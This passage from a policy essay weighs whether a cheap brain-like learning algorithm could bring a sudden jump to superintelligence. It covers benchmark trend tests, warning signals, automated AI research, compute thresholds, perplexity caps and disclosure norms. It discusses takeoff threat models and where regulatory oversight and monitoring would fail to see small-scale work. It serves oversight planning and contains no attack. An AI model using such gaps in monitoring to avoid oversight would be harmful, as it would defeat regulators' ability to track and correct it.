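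On balance the evidence favours Byrnes for the years up to 2023, since nobody has found a set of small changes that together match the transformer's contribution. It gives less support to the rest of his account, because an idea whose value grows with the computing budget looks modest on a small machine, and a researcher who has only that machine could find the idea and discard it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. Byrnes expects the brain's algorithm to be different, because he thinks it needs so little computation that it can be tested fully on cheap hardware, but the history of the transformer provides no example of that.

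### How to test for a jump

A graph with a steep section will always tempt people to see a breakthrough. A better test is to fit competing curves to the earlier data and check which one predicts the later data. The simplest pair is a straight line and a line with a step at time T:

$$y = a + bt \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = a + bt + s\,[t \ge T]$$

The bracket is 1 from time T onwards and 0 before it, so s is the size of the jump. y is best measured in doublings of the data saved, because a steady percentage gain then plots as a straight line.

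In an invented example, a benchmark's record stands at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 3.0 and 3.2 doublings of data efficiency in six successive quarters. A straight line fitted to these figures rises 0.70 doublings a quarter. A stepped line rises 0.20 doublings a quarter, plus a jump of 2.2 doublings, or about 4.6-fold, in the fifth quarter.

| Quarter | Actual record | Straight line predicts | Stepped line predicts |
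|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.69 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 4.40 | 3.6 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The stepped line fits much better. By quarter 8 the straight line predicts a 21-fold saving, but the actual saving is 11-fold. An observer comparing the lines in quarter 5 would have learned nothing, because a step can always be made to pass exactly through a single later point. It takes at least one or two more results to tell a jump from a fluke or from the start of a faster trend.

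Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a fuller version of this test to general ability. Its analysts compared eight curves, including a straight line, a bent line, an exponential and separate lines for reasoning models and others. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. They also removed observations one at a time to see whether a different curve would predict best. Finally, they repeated the analysis with scores interpolated for every day, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

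Three of the four measures had sped up. The pair of separate lines fit these three best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times faster afterwards, but several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Even with dozens of models and a widely recognised change in method, the data couldn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. BabyLM has only three years of results and three sets of tests, which is too little to settle the question.

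Whether progress looks steady or sudden can depend on what it is plotted against. In the Slowrun's unlimited track, the largest improvement came on the second day, when the error fell by 0.138, a third of the total improvement to date. This is an obvious jump when plotted by date, but the only change was that someone trained eight networks instead of one. On a plot of error against the logarithm of GPU time, a straight line from the first record to the last gives an error of 3.255 for that day's computation, close to the actual 3.264.

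Changes in research effort can also make steady progress look sudden. If teams in the invented example had run 1,500 experiments by the fourth quarter and 8,000 by the fifth, the fivefold increase in effort would match the fivefold gain in data saved, and a plot of gains against experiments would show no jump. Falling effort can make progress seem to stall, as it may have done in BabyLM. The number of researchers is also becoming a worse measure of effort, because coding agents can now run many experiments. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used agents in a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, and they completed about 10,000 runs. They were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but struggled to find new ideas and needed human records to build on. Agents like these can produce a long series of small gains with little human effort, whether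 or not a large idea is missing.

A saturated benchmark can hide a sudden gain in data efficiency. On BLiMP, the best BabyLM entry is only 2.5 points below people, so even a perfect copy of a child's learning algorithm would barely raise the score. A benchmark that is too hard can also hide a gain, because a model could learn twice as efficiently and still score at chance on questions about the world. Kim's team avoids both problems by reporting how much data the old method would need to match the new one, a measure with no upper limit.

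Contamination usually makes progress look faster than it is. Several BabyLM teams in 2024 trained on stories or paraphrases written by GPT-4. These counted as a few million words, though GPT-4 itself was trained on far more. The organisers try to prevent tuning to the tests by keeping some of them secret until near the deadline. In 2026 one secret test consisted of questions about everyday physical tasks, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). Simple mistakes can also exaggerate progress. In 2024 many teams first reported 60–70% on the test of world knowledge, well above chance. Michael Hu and colleagues traced most of the improvement to the scoring software, which picked the first answer whenever a model rated both equally. Once they broke ties at random, most of those models fell to between 50% and 60%.

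## Which observations would come early enough to act on

In the invented benchmark example, an observer needed one or two more quarters of results to tell a jump from a fluke. Whether a government can wait that long depends on the lead time, the time between an observation and the event it warns of, which here is the first AI that learns from as little data as a person and can do most of the work people do. To be useful to policy, a signal has to come early enough, be visible to people outside the laboratory, and change somebody's decision. A finished superintelligence would probably settle why brains learn so efficiently, but too late for anyone to use the answer.

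### How the observations compare

The ratings in this table are judgments. Strength is how well a result would distinguish the compact-algorithm account from the costly-prior account. Lead times are for the case where the compact-algorithm account is right, because that case leaves the least time to act.

| Observation | Strength | Lead time | Visible to outsiders? | Risk of false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
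| People lose most of their lead when familiar cues disappear | Weak, because inherited and learned knowledge look alike | Years, since anyone can run the test now | Yes, in published papers | Low, since nobody would act on it alone |
| A human-like prior saves a machine a lot of data on many tasks | Moderate | Years | Usually, if a university does the work | Moderate, because gains often stay in one domain |
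| A trained model needs far more lessons than people to learn an invented skill | Moderate | Years, since anyone can run the test now | Yes, with an open model | Moderate, because poor teaching could also slow the model |
| A new method's data saving grows between 10 and 300 million tokens | Fairly strong | Months to years | Only if the team publishes | High, because such lines often bend later |
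| Neuroscientists identify a simple learning rule in the cortex | Weak until the rule beats backpropagation on a computer | Unknown | Yes for the biology, perhaps not for the engineering | High, because most candidate rules have given no large saving |
| A data-efficiency benchmark jumps | Weak | Months | Yes, on public leaderboards | High, because extra computation can cause a jump |
| A small laboratory matches the frontier from scratch on many tasks | Strong | Weeks, or none | Only if the laboratory announces it | High at first, low once others repeat it |

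The strongest signal comes last because the only way to prove that a method can learn many unrelated tasks from a human amount of data is to build a system that does it, and that system is most of what the warning was supposed to be about. Weaker signals come earlier because they are about parts of the problem.

Testing whether a method's saving grows with scale is probably the most useful compromise. The test needs only small training runs, so it could give a result before anyone has built anything powerful. It would produce many false alarms, but the sensible response to one is to pay another group to repeat the experiment, which costs very little. False alarms would matter much more if the response were to shut down an industry.

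### Two years or less

Byrnes thinks the search for a brain-like algorithm could take a long time, "probably 5 to 25 years", but that the last part will be very quick. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first brain-like system that does anything impressive from superintelligence, which he defines as figuring things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He guesses the gap will last 0 to 2 calendar years, and at the low end one training run would pass both points in the same week.

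His main reason is that he believes intelligence has a simple core, but he also thinks brain-like AI would gain abilities in a different order from language models. A language model acquires useful abilities early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would start from nothing and build up its abilities, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, and getting it well beyond that took little more. Once someone has a working copy of a brain, there are also easy ways to improve it, such as adding neurons, running it faster, or letting many copies share what they learn. He expects training from scratch to take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100 chips.

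If Byrnes is right, most of the usual warning signs will be missing. Until two years, or much less, before the end, the method will look like a niche approach that beats a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters. The research will be so cheap that its developers need no revenue, and their engineers will gain more from improving the system than from launching a product. Byrnes doubts that they will use it much even inside the laboratory. Tests of ability may not help much either, since a system that keeps learning can fail a test and work out the answer later.

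Legislation would take too long. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's obligations for general-purpose models first applied in August 2025. A law on that schedule would arrive two years too late even with the longest time in Byrnes's range.

The estimates are loose guesses, and the interval is short partly because of how Byrnes defines its start. He counts a brain-like system as impressive once it does things that language models can't. As language models improve, that point moves closer to superintelligence, so the interval shrinks even if brain-like AI develops no differently. The earlier stages still happen, but nobody finds them useful. An observer who tracked how much data a system needs, rather than how useful it is, might notice the method well before that interval begins. For example, a toy network that learned ten unrelated puzzles with as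 little practice as a child needs would deserve close attention, even if it made no money and impressed few chatbot users.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, who doubted that the neuroscience literature would quickly supply the missing details, expects much more warning. In his reply to Byrnes, he argues that developers will have an inefficient version of any new method before they have a good one, and that the method will first become useful on a very large cluster. He expects someone to use it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

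Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with language models or with imitation of human data, which would give them useful products sooner and make progress smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with the new method. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answers that people do learn by imitation, whatever one calls it, and that language models apply what they learn from random code to quite different problems. He says the important question is whether engineers can make some use of human data, and they would be free to change the brain's algorithm to do so.

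Byrnes says his claim covers only the time after brain-like AI overtakes language models. He compares today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt points out that this comparison suggests a very different future from the basement scenario. Language models would automate a good deal of human work first, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

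He also uses Go to estimate how long AI might take to pass through the human range. He assumes there are between 100,000 and a million Go players and measures skill in standard deviations from the median player. One version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played at about the level of the world's thousandth-best person after 15 hours of training and somewhat better than the best person after 40 hours. He counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the computation, or about 4 for every tenfold increase. He thinks 2 to 4 is more realistic, partly because a larger version of the program seems to have needed more computation to reach the same two levels.

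He then puts a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one at 7.5, which is 3 beyond the best person. The difference is 5.5. If every tenfold increase in computation adds s standard deviations, the extra computation needed is

$$\text{factor} = 10^{5.5/s}$$

Greenblatt puts this factor at roughly 30 to 300. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. If that held over the whole distance, the factor would be about 38,000. The table shows how long each increase would take if it had to wait for the compute used in the largest training runs to grow at 4.1-fold a year. It also shows the size of the final run if reaching a skilled human level took 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as Byrnes's guess implies.

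| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Extra computation | Years at 4.1-fold growth | Final run from Byrnes's starting point (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 2.3 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 560 times | 4.5 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 7.5 | 8 × 10^26 |

The Go calculation implies several years of warning only if the first skilled system already fills the largest cluster available, as Greenblatt expects. If it runs on one gaming card, as Byrnes expects, there would be almost no warning, because its developer could almost immediately rent 560 times as much computing power in data centres that other companies have already built. Greenblatt himself notes that these data centres could make scaling up pretty fast.

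Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a smooth takeoff to name what would hold back an already impressive system. Greenblatt points to the 1,000-fold shortfall in computing efficiency that he expects in early versions. Closing that gap would take 6.3 years at the threefold yearly rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. It would take two and a half years at MIRI's median estimate for catching up, 16-fold a year, and 20 months at its average of 60-fold. Nobody knows which rate would apply to a method that doesn't exist yet.

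Greenblatt's view fits the history of AI better than Byrnes's. EfficientZero built on MuZero, and predictive coding spent years on small images before anyone trained it on the full ImageNet. But it would be very harmful if planners counted on early warning and got none, so they should probably give Byrnes's schedule more weight than its probability alone suggests.

### When AI does the searching

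In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like programming software. Evidence from late 2026 counts against this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model proposed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or pretraining a language model, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 GPU. The team also paid 24 experts to try the tasks with the same coding agent.

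Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Regardless of chip time, the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating.

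That difference matters if finding a data-efficient algorithm takes a really new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so this is only weak evidence that models can't.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks have clearer scores than much frontier research and need far less computing power. Those are serious limitations if progress depends on enormous training runs. But the search for a compact algorithm would closely resemble their tasks. It would use small networks and little computing power, and it would have one clear score, the error on unseen text after training on a fixed amount of data. Searching for priors may be messier, because a team trying to design a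 drive that directs an AI towards useful experiences over several years has no quick way to score each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

Automated research could therefore shorten both searches, but it would probably shorten the search for an algorithm more. A thousand agents, each as productive as one researcher, would complete Byrnes's estimated 30 person-years of work in 11 days if they never had to wait for experiments. That is an extreme case, but it shows that an estimate in person-years gives little assurance that there will be time to act.

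Agents could also find priors by generating practice material, designing simulated environments and testing thousands of starting networks. In an essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that AI systems confined to a data centre could improve AI research until they produced a highly data-efficient learning algorithm, and that collecting the data to learn most other jobs might then take a few months. It reasons that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's method learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

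Once AI does most of the research, a sudden breakthrough may be poor evidence that the brain relies on a simple algorithm. Automated researchers could complete a very large search for priors in a short time, and outsiders would see the same abrupt progress that finding a simple algorithm would produce. Observations made before then would therefore be more informative than the same observations made later.

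A lack of training material on new methods would slow the early stages. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human explanations and programs that use it. If a model invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that needs a lot of data will be worse at working with its own invention than with the method it replaced. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers can make up for the shortage by generating large amounts of teaching material, but they won't need to once models learn efficiently from a few documents, so the delay would end at about the time the warning was most needed.

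When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgment alone would set off self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that a trend lasting less than a year will continue. Outside evaluators may also find it harder to track further progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

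### Rules that depend on computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The table compares these thresholds with estimates of what brain-like AI might need.

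| Training run or rule | FLOP | Relative to the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, from Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | 1/500 |
| A human lifetime, from a commenter on Byrnes's post | 3 × 10^23 | 1/33 |
| A human lifetime, Forethought's estimate | 10^24 | 1/10 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 1 |
| GPT-4, trained mostly in 2022 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 10 |
| Early brain-like system, from Greenblatt's expectation | 10^27 | 100 |

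The first brain-like systems will far exceed both thresholds if Greenblatt is right and fall far below them if Byrnes is right. The commenter in the table estimated that a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's run would cost about $13,000. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary projects at universities and small companies. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold based on the model's capabilities, but only if it knows the model exists.

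Compute thresholds and monitoring of data centres work well if the brain's advantage comes from size, extra computation or priors that take many large runs to find. They work only partly if it comes from a short algorithm that takes a lot of computation to find, because regulators would see the search but not the people who later copied the result on a few chips.

Better algorithms weaken a cap on training compute more slowly if their savings depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also wanted to restrict research on algorithms, because they expected the compute needed for a given ability to fall threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years. But Gundlach and colleagues' results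 imply that much of the past improvement came from methods that save more as compute budgets grow. With budgets fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months from 2017 to 2025 instead of every 7. At that slower rate, the same model would take about seven years to fit under the cap.

Forethought concludes that a hard cap on compute would be more effective than people had thought, so there is less need to restrict research. This is reasonable if future discoveries resemble the transformer. It would be badly wrong for an algorithm that already worked at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow it from the first day.

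*AI 2040*, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would do the opposite, letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research. Forethought doubts that researchers could avoid finding new methods then. Even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100 at today's training scale, so anyone who tried both would notice.

Some proposals exempt research that uses little computation. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit how much computation AI companies use to improve their models, but they treat activities that need little of it as negligible to keep their definition practical. This is a sensible simplification for the companies and methods of 2026, but if the compact-algorithm account is right, it would exempt the most dangerous work.

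### Limits on what models can do

A rule can instead apply to the finished model's ability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

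OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large corpus. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computation, because a developer who found a more efficient algorithm would reach the perplexity limit sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR commentator who prefers perplexity for much the same reason.

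Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure it on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without changing its score.

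Perplexity would be an even poorer guide to brain-like AI. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. A system that learned as people do might therefore score poorly on perplexity and still be able to start a company or design a weapon. A limit agreed among the largest laboratories also wouldn't bind a small group that hadn't signed it.

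Under the costly-prior account, perplexity is a more reasonable measure to track, because progress comes gradually from a few developers whose models all learn from text. Monitoring would work better under either account if it also measured marginal data efficiency, such as how many lessons a model needs to learn an invented programming language. Language models are weak at this, so a sudden improvement would be easy to notice, and it would matter whichever kind of system produced it.

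### Reporting and publishing algorithms

Neither kind of limit helps if regulators learn about a new method too late. Governments could require large developers to confidentially report any method that cuts the data needed at a fixed amount of computation by, say, a factor of ten. This would be most useful if the costly-prior account is right, or if automated researchers inside large companies make the discoveries. It would do little about small groups, most of which wouldn't know the rule existed.

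Byrnes thinks progress toward brain-like AI comes mainly from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. He considers regulation of this research too unlikely to be worth discussing, and notes that US export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop its spread and that courts struck them down. But because the research is published openly, governments can learn about it without a reporting rule. They only need staff who read it and can repeat the promising experiments.

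The same openness would be dangerous once someone had a method that worked on a few chips. Byrnes thinks the only realistic way to slow down then would be for a group well ahead of the others to keep the algorithm secret and use its lead for testing. He expects this would gain months at best. Under the costly-prior account, publishing a finished prior could also give others the results of years of expensive search, though they might still need large computers to use the prior.

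In computer security, someone who finds a serious flaw tells the affected company first and the public later. A similar compromise might work here, since general secrecy would hide the early signals and publishing everything would spread the final result. Researchers with an unusually large data saving could ask a trusted body to repeat the experiment before they release the details. The arrangement would have to exist before the discovery, because researchers with an exciting result have a strong incentive to publish it immediately. An early widening gap on 100 million tokens should probably still be public, because other groups need the details to check whether it is real.

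### When it pays to wait

Waiting for a signal makes sense when a policy is expensive, the signal is reliable, and there is still enough time to act once it arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compact-algorithm account has a 20% chance of being right, and that if it is, a policy costing 10 units would prevent a loss of 100. Under the other accounts, the policy does nothing useful. Acting now costs 10 whichever account is right, while never acting has an expected loss of 20.

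A government that waits pays for the policy only if it sees a signal. Let p be the probability of the compact-algorithm account, q the chance that the signal comes in time if that account is right, f the chance of a false alarm if it is wrong, c the cost of the policy and D the loss it prevents. The expected loss from waiting is

$$p\,[\,qc + (1-q)D\,] + (1-p)\,fc$$

If f is 10%, waiting is better than acting now when q is above 60%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the cost of the policy.

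| Cost of the policy | Loss if it acts now | Loss if it waits, signal in time 90% of the time | Loss if it waits, signal in time 30% of the time | Waiting beats acting now if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 14.1 | 96% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 60% |
| 30 | 30 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 0% |

A government should adopt the cheap policy at once, even though it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. It should never adopt the most expensive policy before a signal arrives, because doing nothing would cost less on average. But waiting for a signal and then adopting that policy is better than doing nothing, as long as the signal comes in time at least 17% of the time.

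The value of q depends on both the signal and how long the policy takes to put in place. Suppose everyone sees the signal at once and the event is equally likely to come at any time in the following two years, which covers Byrnes's range. A policy that takes four years will never be ready in time. One that takes a year will be ready in time half the time, which isn't enough to justify waiting when the cost is 10. One that takes a month will be ready in time 96% of the time, which makes waiting clearly better.

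So preparation can make waiting a good choice where it would otherwise be reckless. Imposing strict controls on small-scale AI research today, for instance, would be a very heavy burden to accept for a 20% possibility. Drafting the controls, deciding who could activate them, and agreeing on what evidence would justify doing so would be much less burdensome. This preparation would also expose practical problems, such as whether any government could enforce the controls. If none could, q is zero however early the signal comes.

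### Measures that make sense under both accounts

A small public team that tries to replicate claims of data efficiency would be among the cheapest sources of early evidence. It could use private tests to check whether each reported saving grows with scale. If brains learn from little data because of a simple algorithm, the team might give several months' warning. If they rely on costly evolved priors, its results would show how fast developers were building up priors, and in which domains. The team would need agreed procedures for withholding details, because its reports could otherwise spread the method it was watching for.

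Developers also need to protect their algorithms as carefully as their trained models. An employee could memorize a short algorithm, whereas stealing a frontier model requires copying terabytes of data. Good security would also slow the spread of a prior that was expensive to find, and would give whoever found the algorithm or the prior a chance to test it before competitors caught up.

Byrnes argues that research on making AI systems safe has to start before brain-like AI looks important, because there may be no time afterwards. He recommends developing test procedures for contained systems now and studying how the brain's drives produce its motives. The work on drives would be useful even if he is wrong about a simple algorithm, because developers who install human-like priors may decide to install human-like drives too. He also suggests that governments state publicly that AI companies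 may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. This would take almost no effort, and a joint slowdown would be hard to arrange in a few weeks if every company's lawyers first had to settle whether it was legal.

Existing thresholds are worth keeping even though they would miss a system running on Byrnes's gaming card. They cover the largest developers, which are also best placed to run an expensive search for priors or to have thousands of automated researchers look for an algorithm. But a government that relied on thresholds alone would be assuming that the first data-efficient AI will need a large computer, so it should also fund people to look for evidence against that assumption.
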